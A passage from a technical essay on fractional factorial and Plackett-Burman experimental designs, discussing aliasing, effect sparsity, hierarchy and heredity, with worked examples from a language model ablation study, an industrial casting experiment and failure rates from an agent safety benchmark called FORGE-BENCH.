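Five factors are the most that 16 runs can hold at resolution V, and *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* has exactly that design. Biswa Sengupta, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, used it to test five changes to a small language model:

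- G, a gate on the output of the attention layers, paid for by narrower layers elsewhere
- M, a training algorithm called Muon
- S, extra normalisation of the signals inside the model
- E, mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks
- H, a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent kind called Gated DeltaNet

Each model had about 51.5 million active parameters and trained on about 300 million tokens. The defining relation is I = GMSEH, so the 16 configurations are those with an odd number of changes switched on. Five have one change, ten have three and one has all five. The second random seed for each configuration also changed the training data.

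Averaged over both seeds, expert layers reduced the prediction error by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made no clear difference. Six of the ten estimated pairwise interactions exceeded the noise margin of 0.0043 nats. The largest was M×H, at +0.0122, so switching on either Muon or the hybrid reduced the other's benefit by about 0.024 nats. With both seeds, the model with all five changes had the lowest error of the 16.

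Sengupta concedes that these readings assume the three-factor and four-factor interactions are negligible. Every main effect, including the gate's, shares its estimate with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction shares its estimate with a three-factor one, so that GM = SEH and MH = GSE. The design also included no configuration with exactly four changes, so a model builder cannot tell from the gate's near-zero average effect whether to remove it from the version with all five.

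The main conclusions are probably safe anyway, because the largest pairwise estimate is only about an eighth of the largest main effect. In FORGE-BENCH, by contrast, the D×O interaction is exactly as large as the main effect of D. The pairwise results from the small models deserve more caution because they require the assumption to hold for three-factor interactions. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) uses the same 16-run design more conservatively. It screens five factors, including model depth and batch size, for main effects only, and leaves interactions to a separate experiment with fewer factors.

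Sengupta's choice of 16 configurations is also open to question because, with two seeds each, they required 32 training runs, enough to test every combination of the five changes once with no aliasing. The only repeats for measuring the noise would then have been three extra runs of the configuration with the hybrid alone.

### Whether a fraction saves anything

*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) shows that when the total number of samples is fixed, a fraction generally does not give more precise estimates, even though it puts more samples into each run.

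In a half fraction, each combination gets twice as many samples as in the full factorial, which halves the variance of its average. But each combination also has twice the weight in the estimate, which multiplies its contribution to the estimate's variance by four. The net effect is that each combination contributes twice as much, but there are half as many combinations, so the variance of the estimate stays the same.

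Chen proves the result for regular fractions (those built by the multiplication rule) and balanced designs, with units assigned to combinations at random. A unit is whatever receives one combination and yields one outcome, such as a patient or, in a language model test, one attempt at a task. The equality holds for the estimated variance averaged over all the fractions in a family, which for a half fraction means both halves. A particular half can have a lower or higher variance than the full design. In one simulation with three factors and 400 units, the variance, multiplied by 400, was 7.9 for one half, 1.4 for the other and 4.7 for the full design. A tester who somehow knew which half was less noisy could get a more precise estimate by choosing it.

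Fractions have one advantage in precision. If the aliased effects vary from unit to unit, estimates from a fraction have a smaller true variance on average than estimates from the full design. The usual standard errors do not reflect this gain, so the tester could not report a narrower confidence interval.

A tester with ten settings and a budget of 2,048 independent outputs can sample 128 outputs in each of 16 runs, or two outputs in each of the 1,024 combinations. Either way, the tester estimates each main effect by comparing 1,024 outputs with the other 1,024, and the standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points. In the full design, which includes all 1,024 combinations, no effect is aliased with another. Two outputs are too few to estimate the failure rate of any single combination, but the tester can still pool outputs across combinations to study a few settings at a time. If a failure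 needs three particular settings to be on, 256 of the outputs in the full design will have all three on. The 16-run design also has 256 such outputs for most groups of three, but for the eight incomplete groups it has either 512 or zero.

The full design also lets the tester check the assumption behind a fraction, which is that the aliased effects are zero. Chen's test splits the full data into fractions and compares their estimates, which should agree if the assumption holds. In FORGE-BENCH, the two halves give estimates for pressure of 26.0 and −19.7 points, about 14 standard errors apart if the trajectories are independent. A tester who ran only one half could not make this comparison. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss a small aliased effect, and Chen warns against using the result to decide how to analyse the same data.

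Software can switch each setting on or off at random before every output, so the tester does not have to write out 1,024 configurations by hand. The UK AI Security Institute did much the same with its 7.4 million combinations. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proves that switching each factor on with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating all effects up to a chosen order. The proof assumes that interactions above that order are zero, but the tester does not have to exclude any combination beforehand.

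There is little reason to run only a fraction of the combinations when settings are easy to switch and the cost is per sampled output. In FORGE-BENCH, building the 16 simulated work domains used across all the experiments probably took the most effort, and each domain could in principle run under any combination of the three switches.

### When combinations are expensive

Let c be the cost of setting up one combination and s the cost of one output. A test with R runs and N outputs in total costs cR + sN. For ten settings and 2,048 outputs, the full design costs about twice as much as the 16-run design if c = 2s, and nearly 29 times as much if c = 100s.

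Some deployment settings do take this much work to test. A new way of splitting documents for retrieval means rebuilding the search index. Some combinations of tools may need their own simulated back end, and a company may want a person to review every complete configuration before an agent runs with it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes an experiment on eight parts of a retrieval system. The experimenters selected 242 of the 30,720 possible configurations. Because some parts had more than two options, they used a search algorithm that starts from a random selection and keeps swapping configurations to make the estimates more precise overall. Their statistical model has 232 parameters, which leaves only ten degrees of freedom for estimating noise.

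A clearer case of a fraction chosen for convenience comes from medicine. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on how to give feedback to hospital staff. ENACT tested six changes to the feedback on 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. The investigators used 32 of the 64 combinations for logistical reasons, which saved them from preparing another 32 versions of the feedback. They chose the number of participants separately, to have a good chance of detecting modest main effects.

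### When most combinations are not allowed

A tester may also be restricted to certain combinations of factors. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) study experiments with a "treatment cardinality constraint", which requires every run to have the same number of factors switched on. Their example is a search for instructions that help a language model solve school mathematics problems. They had 15 candidate instructions, such as "Think through this step by step", and allowed exactly three in each prompt, because models tend to follow instructions less well when there are many at once. They tested 21 of the 455 possible prompts on the same 200 problems with Llama 3.1 8B.

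An ordinary fraction cannot satisfy this rule because it switches each factor on in half of the runs, so a prompt would contain seven or eight of the 15 instructions on average. Under the rule, each instruction appears in only a fifth of the prompts, and the presence or absence of any 14 instructions determines whether the fifteenth is present. The columns are therefore no longer independent, and the tester can compare instructions only with one another. Xie and colleagues instead look for a set of prompts in which all instructions appear about equally often, as do all pairs of instructions.

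Xie and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing the 21 prompts and checked the results on new problems, of which the model solved about 83% without any added instructions. For each method, they combined the three instructions that had looked most harmful, and in eight of the nine cases this lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. Instructions to set up equations or to organise the information in a table caused much of the drop. Combining the three that had looked most helpful never raised accuracy by more than 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Prompts chosen at random did about as well in this check as the best of the balanced sets. Xie and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the random set gave much less precise estimates of some effects than of others. But the check gives little evidence that balancing made the conclusions more accurate.

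The larger problem for safety testing is that the 21 prompts include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of instructions, since each prompt contains only three pairs. If two instructions caused a failure only in combination, there would be a good chance that no prompt contained both. The same 4,200 model calls could have covered all 455 prompts that the rule allows, with about nine problems each, and every pair would then have appeared in 13 prompts. Because some problems are harder than others, the comparisons would have been somewhat noisier unless the problems were assigned to prompts carefully.

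## Plackett-Burman designs and partial aliasing

Ordinary two-level fractional factorial designs have run counts that are powers of two, so 11 factors need at least 16 runs. Plackett-Burman designs allow other multiples of four, such as 12, 20 or 24. A design with N runs can test up to N − 1 two-level factors, so 12 runs are enough for 11 factors.

Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published these designs in 1946, while working at the British Ministry of Supply. According to PharmTech's *placket burman designs*, they were studying tolerances in a mechanical assembly, and according to Wu, they wanted to save experimental cost during the war. They assumed that interactions between factors were negligible, in which case no other plan of the same size estimates the main effects more precisely. Otherwise, each main effect estimate includes a fixed fraction of many interactions, which is called *partial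 aliasing*.

### Twelve runs from one row

The 12-run design starts from a single row of 11 signs:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

Moving every sign one place to the left, and the first sign to the end, gives the second run. Ten such shifts give the first 11 runs, and the twelfth has every factor at its low level. The last column of the table shows the results, rounded to two decimals, of a metal casting experiment that Wu uses as an example.

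| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Lifetime (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | 6.06 |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 4.73 |
| 3 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 4.63 |
| 4 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | 5.90 |
| 5 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 7.00 |
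| 6 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | 5.75 |
| 7 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | 5.68 |
| 8 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | 6.61 |
| 9 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | 5.82 |
| 10 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 5.92 |
| 11 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 5.86 |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 4.81 |

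Each factor is on in six of the 12 runs, and each of the four on/off combinations of any two factors appears in three runs. The main effects are therefore not aliased with one another.

Some Plackett-Burman designs are ordinary fractional factorial designs. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, distinguish *geometric* designs, whose run count is a power of two, from *non-geometric* ones. In a geometric design, two effects are either orthogonal or fully aliased, as in the plan for seven settings in eight runs. In the 12-run design, which is non-geometric, the product of two columns is never another column, so no two-factor interaction is fully aliased with a single main effect.

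### One third of every interaction

The signs in column 4 match those of the product of columns 6 and 7 in runs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and differ in runs 1, 9, 11 and 12. Eight matches minus four differences, divided by 12 runs, is 1/3, so the estimate for the factor in column 4 contains its main effect plus a third of the interaction between factors 6 and 7.

Koutra, Egorova and colleagues (2024) state in *MOODE* that each two-factor interaction in this design biases the main effect of every factor outside it, with a coefficient of plus or minus one third. The interaction is orthogonal to the main effects of its own two factors. With 11 factors, each main effect is therefore biased by the 45 interactions among the other ten, each contributing plus or minus a third of its size.

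Partial aliasing replaces one large error with nine moderate ones, without making the problem smaller overall. Each interaction biases nine main effects by one third of its size, and the squares of the nine fractions add up to 9 × 1/9 = 1, the same as for one full alias.

### Eleven settings with the FORGE-BENCH rates

The rates Ying and colleagues measured show how large those moderate errors could be. Suppose a tester puts goal pressure (P), degraded limits (D) and the unsafe tool (O) in columns 1, 2 and 3, and fills the other eight columns with settings that have no effect. The failure rate of every run then follows from the full experiment: 60.7% in run 4, 49.3% in runs 3 and 11, 10.0% in runs 2 and 10, 8.7% in run 8, and zero in the rest. These rates are calculated, since nobody has run this screening experiment.

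The D×O interaction of 22.8 points shifts each of the other nine main effects by 7.6 points, up or down. The interactions involving P are much smaller and change these figures slightly.

| Setting | Effect in the full experiment | Estimate from the 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| O | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| D | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| P | 3.2 | −4.4 |
| Eight inert settings | 0 | between 4.9 and 8.7 in size, three positive and five negative |

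Pressure ranks last of the 11 settings, below all eight inert ones, and its estimate has the wrong sign. With 150 independent trajectories per run, the standard error of each estimate would be about 1.4 points, so all 11 would pass a significance test. A tester who accepted the table's estimates as true effects might remove a harmless retrieval system.

Chang and Li prove that the usual estimates from a Plackett-Burman design are unbiased. This is compatible with aliasing because they define a causal effect as a comparison over only the 12 tested combinations. By that definition, an inert setting in the example has an "effect" of up to 8.7 points, even though switching it on or off would not change the failure rate of any configuration. Their result is useful for working out sampling error but does not protect against aliasing.

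### Finding an interaction without further runs

Until the 1990s, most experimenters used these designs for main effects only and hoped that the interactions were small. Hamada and Wu argued in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing* (1992) that partial aliasing could be an advantage. When the columns for a main effect and an interaction agree in two thirds of the runs rather than all of them, the two effects predict different results in the remaining third.

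An interaction also contributes to the estimates from nine columns, with a known pattern of signs. In a design with 11 factors, nine main effects, each a third as large as the interaction, could produce exactly the same results. The method relies on effect sparsity, the assumption that few effects are large, to treat one large interaction as more likely than nine main effects that happen to match its pattern.

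The procedure, as Xu, Phoa and Wong (2009) describe it in *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs*, has three steps:

1. Estimate the main effects and select those that stand out.
2. Keep these, and consider every two-factor interaction that involves at least one selected factor (a form of effect heredity). Add the candidate that most improves the fit, then the next, until no other is significant.
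3. Keep what step 2 selected, bring back all the main effects as candidates, and select again in the same way.

The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

Hamada and Wu's best-known example is the casting experiment, which Hunter, Hodi and Eager published in 1982. It measured how long weld-repaired castings lasted under repeated stress. Seven factors, A to G, occupied columns 1 to 7, and the other four columns were unused. These letters are unrelated to those in FORGE-BENCH, and D here is a heat treatment. The coefficients below come from the unrounded results. They are on the log-lifetime scale, and each is half the corresponding effect.

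In step 1, F stands out with a coefficient of 0.458. D comes next with −0.258, but its p-value is about 0.2. Hunter, Hodi and Eager stopped there, with a model of F and D that explained 59% of the variation among the 12 results (R² = 0.59). They were uneasy about this model because earlier work had found the opposite effect for the heat treatment.

Step 2 covers the six interactions that involve F. The coefficient for FG is −0.459, and the next largest, for FE, is −0.087. A model with F and FG has R² = 0.89, compared with 0.45 for F alone. In step 3, D is the best of the returning main effects, but it raises R² only to 0.92, which is not enough to keep it, so the final model contains F and FG.

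The main effects show why this is convincing. Each column other than F and G should contain a third of the FG interaction, or 0.153, with a sign that the design determines.

| Column | Estimated coefficient | Part due to FG | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.147 | 0.153 | −0.006 |
| C | −0.123 | −0.153 | 0.030 |
| D | −0.258 | −0.153 | −0.105 |
| E | 0.075 | 0.153 | −0.078 |
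| F | 0.458 | 0 | 0.458 |
| G | 0.092 | 0 | 0.092 |
| 8 (unused) | 0.223 | 0.153 | 0.070 |
| 9 (unused) | 0.226 | 0.153 | 0.073 |
| 10 (unused) | 0.040 | 0.153 | −0.113 |
| 11 (unused) | −0.121 | −0.153 | 0.032 |

All nine affected columns have the sign that FG predicts, and subtracting its predicted contribution leaves almost nothing in A, B and C. This agreement is not fully independent evidence for FG, because the FG estimate is itself a third of the signed sum of those nine coefficients. The unused columns are stronger evidence of interactions, because they have no factor assigned to them and anything in them beyond noise must come from interactions.

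The average log lifetime is 4.72 when F and G are both low, 5.82 when only G is high, 6.56 when only F is high, and 5.82 when both are high. Because of this interaction, raising G increases the average by 1.10 when F is low and reduces it by 0.74 when F is high. These effects largely cancel, so G's main effect is close to zero, and an analyst who looked only at main effects would discard G.

Xu and colleagues say that the FG interaction explains the puzzling sign of D, since adding a third of FG to a small positive effect could make the estimate negative. That is possible, but the data do not establish it. When F, FG and D are fitted together, D still has a coefficient of −0.12 (95% interval about −0.29 to 0.05). FG therefore accounts for more than half of D's apparent effect, but the sign of the remainder is uncertain. Hunter, Hodi and Eager had instead suspected an interaction between D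 and E. DE is orthogonal to D in this design, so it cannot have biased the estimate, though the heat treatment might still have had a different effect at the level of E used in earlier studies.

The same procedure would work well on the calculated FORGE-BENCH rates. O and D have by far the largest main effects, so the tester would consider their interaction in step 2, and adding it raises R² from 0.74 to 0.99. When the other settings are added to that model one at a time, the inert ones have estimates of 1.1 to 2.7 points in absolute value, and pressure has an estimate of +3.2 points, the same as in the full experiment. With a standard error of about 1.4 points, the tester still could not be sure that pressure mattered more than the inert settings. But the D×O interaction would be clear, and the tester would not attribute its effect to the retrieval system.

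There is one trap in step 1. With 150 outputs per run, all 11 main effects differ significantly from zero, so a tester who selected on significance would carry every setting forward and have all 55 interactions to choose from. It is better to look for effects that are large compared with the other effects, as a half-normal plot does. (This plot ranks the effects by size and shows which of them lie off the line that noise would produce.)

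### What the unused columns can show

IUPAC's *Plackett−Burman design*, an entry in the chemists' standard glossary, recommends filling unused columns with dummy factors and using their estimates to measure noise. The casting experiment shows that an interaction can inflate this measure. The four unused columns give a standard error of 0.171 for each coefficient, but once FG is in the model, the leftover variation gives only 0.075. The FG interaction was partially aliased with the unused columns, which made the real effects look less certain.

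Experimenters rely on dummy factors, which are columns with no setting assigned to them, to estimate error because repeating a run on a casting or a chemical batch is expensive. Koutra and colleagues point out that these designs usually leave little or no replication from which to do so. A language model tester samples many outputs in every run and can measure the noise directly, so the dummy columns can be used to detect interactions instead. If a dummy column's estimate is several standard errors from zero, some interaction must be large. A tester with eight settings has three such columns without adding runs.

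This works only if the standard error accounts for everything that varies between runs. If all the outputs in one run share a badly worded prompt, that prompt can also produce a large estimate in an empty column.

### How many models fit

The casting data were an easy case for the method. Of the 21 possible interactions among the seven factors, FG gives R² = 0.89 when added to F, and the next best, AE, gives 0.66. Other experiments are less clear. Wu notes that in the 12-run design with 11 factors, the number of models that contain all the main effects and some of the interactions can be close to a million. Most of them would fit badly or be absurdly complicated, so a tester would not have to take them all seriously, but there are too many for an analyst to simply try a few and keep the best.

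Hamada and Wu's procedure adds one effect at a time, so it can settle on a model without trying a better one. This seems to have happened with another of their examples, an 18-run experiment on a device that measures blood glucose. Yu and Joseph (2024), in *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote*, compare analyses of its data. The stepwise procedure selected effects of factors E and F, with R² = 0.68. A Bayesian search by Chipman, Hamada and Wu (1997) selected effects of B and H instead, with R² = 0.86. If these factors had been deployment settings, a safety team would have changed different settings depending on which analysis it used.

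Yu and Joseph's method, the *hierarchical garrote*, is meant to automate the choice. It first estimates all the effects together, using a prior under which interactions tend to be smaller than main effects and to involve important factors. It then multiplies each estimate by a shrinkage factor, which can be zero, and keeps an interaction only if it also keeps at least one of its two factors. On the glucose data it also favours B and H, with eight effects and R² = 0.97, although eight is a lot to estimate from 18 runs. On the casting data it gives F a coefficient of 0.44 and FG a coefficient of −0.43, and keeps three more effects of 0.05 or less.

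Yu and Joseph also generated data from a known model with one main effect, A, and two interactions, AB and AC, in 12 runs. Over 100 repetitions, their method found all three, while an older version of the garrote never found AC. This is encouraging, but the noise was small and the true model followed the pattern built into the prior. Testing the method on interactions whose factors have no main effects would be more informative.

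Other analysts have adapted general-purpose regression methods, such as the adaptive lasso in *A New Analysis Strategy for Designs With Complex Aliasing* (2020). A good fit alone is not a reason to trust such a method. Yu and Joseph report that one lasso-based method reached an R² of 100% on the casting data, but its model used 11 effects and an average to describe 12 results, and a model with that many terms would fit nearly any 12 numbers.

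### Any three settings

The best argument for non-geometric designs is the set of combinations they test, which is useful even without a clever analysis. In the 12-run design, any three columns contain all eight combinations of their levels, four once and four twice. If only three settings matter, the tester therefore has a full factorial experiment in those three, whichever they are. In the FORGE-BENCH example, a tester who knew to look only at P, D and O could estimate all seven effects from the 12 runs without aliasing.

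No combination can be missing from the 12-run design. Suppose three settings were never all on together. Any two of them are on together in three runs, so the third would have to be off in those runs. The same reasoning for the other pairs leaves only four of the eight combinations, each in three runs. A fourth setting balanced against all three would then have to be on in exactly half of each group of three runs, which is impossible. In a 16-run design, each group would have four runs, so the argument fails. Xu and colleagues report that a computer search by Lin and Draper found all eight combinations for every three settings in the 12-, 20-, 24-, 28- and 36-run designs, but not in those with 16 or 32 runs.

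This guarantee is valuable in a safety test because the eight-run plan for seven settings could miss a failure that occurs only when three settings combine, depending on the choice of signs. The 12-run design tests that combination in at least one run, and it accommodates eleven settings.

The tester still has to work out which three settings matter, and factor sparsity (the assumption that few factors matter, however they combine) may not be enough for this. In the earlier case, failures occur at a rate of 60.7% with P, D and O all on and never otherwise. Only run 4 has all three on, so only run 4 would have failures. All eleven main effects would then be 10.1 points in size (60.7 divided by 6), positive for the six settings that are on in that run and negative for the other five. No main effect would stand out, so the Hamada-Wu procedure would have no starting point.

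The tester could rule out any pair of switched-on settings, since every pair is on together in three runs. But the six settings that are on in run 4 form 20 groups of three, and for ten of these groups, run 4 is the only run with all three settings on. These ten groups explain the data equally well, even with unlimited samples. The tester would know that a dangerous configuration exists but would need further runs to find its cause.

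With four active settings the guarantee weakens, because 12 runs cannot contain all 16 combinations. Wang and Wu showed in 1995 that the 12-run design can still estimate the four main effects and all six two-factor interactions among any four factors, provided that higher-order interactions are negligible. Xu and colleagues call this a *hidden projection* property. The property concerns estimation, so it does not help if the dangerous combination is never run. In the table above, half of the 330 groups of four settings are never all on together. A tester worried about such failures can reverse every sign in the design, which turns run 12 into a run with everything on. The aliases keep their size, but the design loses its baseline run with everything off.

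Each run also needs enough outputs, because some combinations of three settings appear in only one run. With ten outputs per run, a combination that fails 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of showing no failures. With 150 outputs, this is very unlikely, and the standard error of a failure rate near 50% is about four percentage points.

Chang and Li describe four applications of Plackett-Burman designs: extracting microplastics from sediment, two drug formulations and a biosensor. The original analyses screened for main effects. In one of the drug studies, the experimenters used 12 runs to narrow eight factors to three, then ran a full factorial experiment on those three. This is a sensible use of the design if the screening kept the right factors. A brief search found no published safety evaluation of a language model that used a Plackett-Burman design. A tester could get a first indication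 of how well one would work by selecting the rows of an existing full factorial experiment on agents that match a 12-run design and comparing their results with those of the full set.

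## Effect sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

A 12-run Plackett-Burman design gives 12 results, but its 11 factors have 11 main effects and 55 two-factor interactions. The results alone cannot determine 66 effects, so the analyst must also make assumptions about which effects are likely to be large. The usual assumptions are effect sparsity, factor sparsity, effect hierarchy and effect heredity, and all four come from long experience with physical experiments. Whether they suit a test of a language model depends on what each one means, which step of the analysis relies on it, and what kind of failure the tester is looking for.

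Statisticians state these assumptions in terms of *active* effects, meaning effects large enough to matter. In practice, an effect counts as active if it passes a test that distinguishes it from noise.

### Two kinds of sparsity

Effect sparsity means that few effects are active. Factor sparsity means that few factors matter, through either main effects or interactions. *A Graphical Comparison of Screening Designs using Support Recovery Probabilities* (2023) states the two together, but one can hold without the other. Ten settings have 1,023 possible main effects and interactions. If all ten settings had main effects and none interacted, only ten effects would be active, so there would be effect sparsity without factor sparsity. If only three settings mattered but they interacted in every possible way, there would be factor sparsity, but the seven active effects could show up in almost half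 of the 15 estimates from a 16-run design.

The first step of an analysis, picking out the estimates too large to be noise, relies on effect sparsity. When there are no repeated runs, half-normal plots and similar methods treat most of the estimates as noise and compare the rest with them. If most estimates contain real effects, these methods overestimate the noise, and the real effects look like noise.

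Factor sparsity supports the next step, in which the analyst ignores the factors that seem inactive and treats the runs as a full factorial experiment in the rest. A 12-run Plackett-Burman design contains all eight combinations of any three settings, but this helps little if six settings matter. Woods and Lewis warn that without factor sparsity, a small experiment may not reliably detect the active factors, and the experimenter will need a much larger one.

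### Hierarchy

Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions of three or more factors. This is why experimenters prefer high-resolution designs, which alias main effects only with high-order interactions, and why analysts leave those interactions out of their models. When hierarchy fails, the omitted interactions bias the estimates by amounts that depend on the alias matrix.

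Analysts also use hierarchy to decide which of several aliased effects to attribute an estimate to. In the first half of FORGE-BENCH, this would lead them to attribute all three estimates to main effects, which is about right for degraded limits and the unsafe tool but badly wrong for pressure.

### Heredity

Effect heredity concerns the *parents* of an interaction, which are the main effects of its factors. Hamada and Wu introduced the term in 1992, although *STAR* (2017) traces the idea back to work by Yates in 1937. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, distinguished a strong and a weak form by using three probabilities:

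- p₁₁, that a two-factor interaction is active if both parents are active
- p₀₁, that it is active if exactly one parent is
- p₀₀, that it is active if neither is

Strong heredity sets both p₀₁ and p₀₀ to zero, while weak heredity sets only p₀₀ to zero. Chipman also suggested "relaxed" versions that replace the zeros with small numbers, so that overwhelming data can still override the assumption.

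When aliased effects are of the same order, hierarchy cannot help choose between them, but heredity can. At resolution IV, for example, the two-factor interactions A×B and C×D may share one estimate. If A and B have active main effects while C and D do not, heredity favours A×B. Yu and Joseph say the usual way to analyse ordinary fractional designs is to find the estimates that stand out, then use hierarchy and heredity to choose among the aliases.

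Heredity also reduces the number of candidate models. Seven factors have seven main effects and 21 two-factor interactions, which allow 2²⁸ models, or about 268 million. If a model has i main effects, strong heredity allows only the i(i − 1)/2 interactions among those factors. By Chipman's formulas, about 2.4 million models satisfy strong heredity and 49 million satisfy weak heredity.

Many experimenters implicitly assume strong heredity. They screen for main effects, drop the factors that show none, and study interactions among the rest. Woods and Lewis write that this strategy "relies on a firm belief in" strong heredity, since it cannot detect an interaction that involves a dropped factor. They cite industrial experiments in which strong heredity may not have held. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still builds the assumption into a new method, partly because it keeps the computation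 manageable.

Whether heredity holds can depend on how the factor levels are coded. With −1/+1 coding, the D×O interaction in FORGE-BENCH has two active parents. With 0/1 coding, the coefficients are 8.7 points for O, 1.3 for P×O, 40.7 for D×O, 10.0 for P×D×O and zero for the rest. D×O then has only one active parent, so the same data satisfy weak heredity but not strong heredity. Chipman illustrates a related problem. If a model contains an interaction but only one of its parents, shifting and rescaling the factors can turn it into a different model. Chipman cites a 1990 proof by Peixoto that a model with both parents can still describe the same data after such a change. Claims about how often heredity holds therefore need to state the coding, and the figures below use −1/+1.

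### Evidence from 113 industrial responses

The best-known evidence comes from Xiang Li's study at MIT, which was also published with Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) collected 46 published experiments from fields such as chemistry, materials and manufacturing. All were full factorials with two levels per factor, so no effect was aliased with another. Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 113 responses to analyse.

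Li needed one rule for judging which effects were active, and chose Lenth's method because it works without repeated runs. The method estimates the noise from the effects themselves:

s₀ = 1.5 × the median size of all the effects

PSE = 1.5 × the median size of those effects smaller than 2.5 s₀

margin of error = t × PSE

PSE stands for pseudo standard error. The second line re-estimates the noise after removing obviously large effects. The multiplier t is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one third of the number of effects. An effect is classed as active if its size exceeds the margin of error.

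In FORGE-BENCH, the median size of the seven effects is 3.2 points, so s₀ is 4.75 and the second step removes any effect above 11.9. The remaining four effects have a median of 2.8, which makes the PSE 4.25. For seven effects t is 3.76, so the margin of error is 16.0 points. The unsafe tool (32.2), degraded limits (22.8) and their interaction (22.8) are active, but the four effects involving pressure are not.

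Li's totals over the 113 responses were as follows.

| Kind of effect | Possible | Active | Share active | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% | 37–46% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% | 9–14% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% | 4.5–9.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% | 0.8–7.1% |

The share of effects that are active falls steadily from main effects to higher-order interactions, as hierarchy predicts, and so does their typical size. After Li rescaled each response to run from 0 to 100, the median main effect was about four times the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice the median three-factor interaction. But many interactions were larger than the median main effect, and main effects were not very sparse, with two in five active.

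The chance that an interaction was active depended heavily on its parents.

| Active parents | Two-factor interaction active | Three-factor interaction active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48% | 1.2% |
| One | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Two | 33% | 6.7% |
| Three | – | 15% |

These percentages and the totals imply that, of the 63 active two-factor interactions, roughly 53 had two active parents, nine had one and one had none. Weak heredity therefore held for nearly all of them, but about one in six violated strong heredity. *Structured variable selection and estimation* (2010) cites the study as showing that an "overwhelming majority" of real experiments conform with heredity, which is a fair description for weak heredity but somewhat overstates the support for strong heredity.

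### What the rates imply for aliased effects

Li's rates also show how far an analyst can trust these assumptions when choosing between two aliased effects. Suppose that exactly one of A×B and C×D is active, and treat their chances of being active as independent. If A and B are active and C and D are not, the odds in favour of A×B are about 100 to 1. If C is also active, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, so heredity is still a good guide.

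Hierarchy is a much less reliable guide in a case like the half of FORGE-BENCH, where the main effect of pressure is aliased with D×O. In industry, a main effect had a 41% chance of being active, and an interaction with two active parents had a 33% chance. If D and O are both active, the odds in favour of pressure are (0.41 × 0.67) to (0.59 × 0.33), or about 1.4 to 1. Even in industry, attributing the result to the main effect would be little better than a guess.

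Three-factor interactions may also be a bigger problem than their low rate suggests, because so many are possible. Li calculates that a system with 12 factors would have about 22 active interactions, about 15 involving three factors and seven involving two. This is a long extrapolation, since 105 of the 113 responses came from experiments with three or four factors.

### Limits of the evidence

One experiment strongly influenced these results. It tested how seven factors affect drag in a wet clutch, whose plates run in oil. By Lenth's method, five of the seven main effects were active, along with nine two-factor and seven three-factor interactions. This one response supplied more than a quarter of the active three-factor interactions in the study.

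The clutch data also show how strong heredity fails. The grooving of the friction material had a main effect close to zero, but five of the nine active two-factor interactions involved it. Its average effect on drag had opposite signs at the two rotation speeds. An engineer who screened for main effects would have dropped the grooving. These five interactions were more than half of the roughly nine in the whole study with just one active parent, so the 4.5% figure depends heavily on one clutch. Li's confidence intervals treat the effects as independent draws, and they would be wider if they allowed for such clusters or for several responses coming from the same experiment.

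Li tested for active effects with Lenth's method, which may make the results look sparser than they are because it assumes that most effects are noise. In a three-factor experiment, it can never find more than four of the seven effects active. An error in the other direction is also likely because, as Li points out, experimenters often run a full factorial only after a smaller experiment has removed the unimportant factors. This would raise the share of active effects in the full factorial.

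Yu and Joseph cite a second meta-analysis, by Ockuly and colleagues in 2017, which supports the same assumptions for response surface experiments. Engineers usually run these experiments late in a project to fine-tune a few factors.

It is harder to say whether any of this carries over to software settings. The industrial responses were mostly continuous quantities, such as drag torque or the brightness of paper, rather than rates of rare failures. Li gives two reasons for hierarchy, both concerning how engineers work. Engineers tend to change factors by small amounts, and almost any smooth response is close to a straight line over a small range. They also choose variables that make a system simple to describe, as when aeronautical engineers use a wing's area and aspect ratio instead of its span and chord. Giving an agent a tool that can delete files is not a small change in a continuous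 variable, and settings such as "retrieval on or off" were not chosen to make their effects on failures additive.

The algebra of three simple failures shows more directly where the assumptions do not hold. In each case below, y is the failure rate of a run, p is the rate when the conditions for failure are met, and each x is the sign of a setting, +1 or −1. The deployment examples are hypothetical.

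### A failure that needs several settings together

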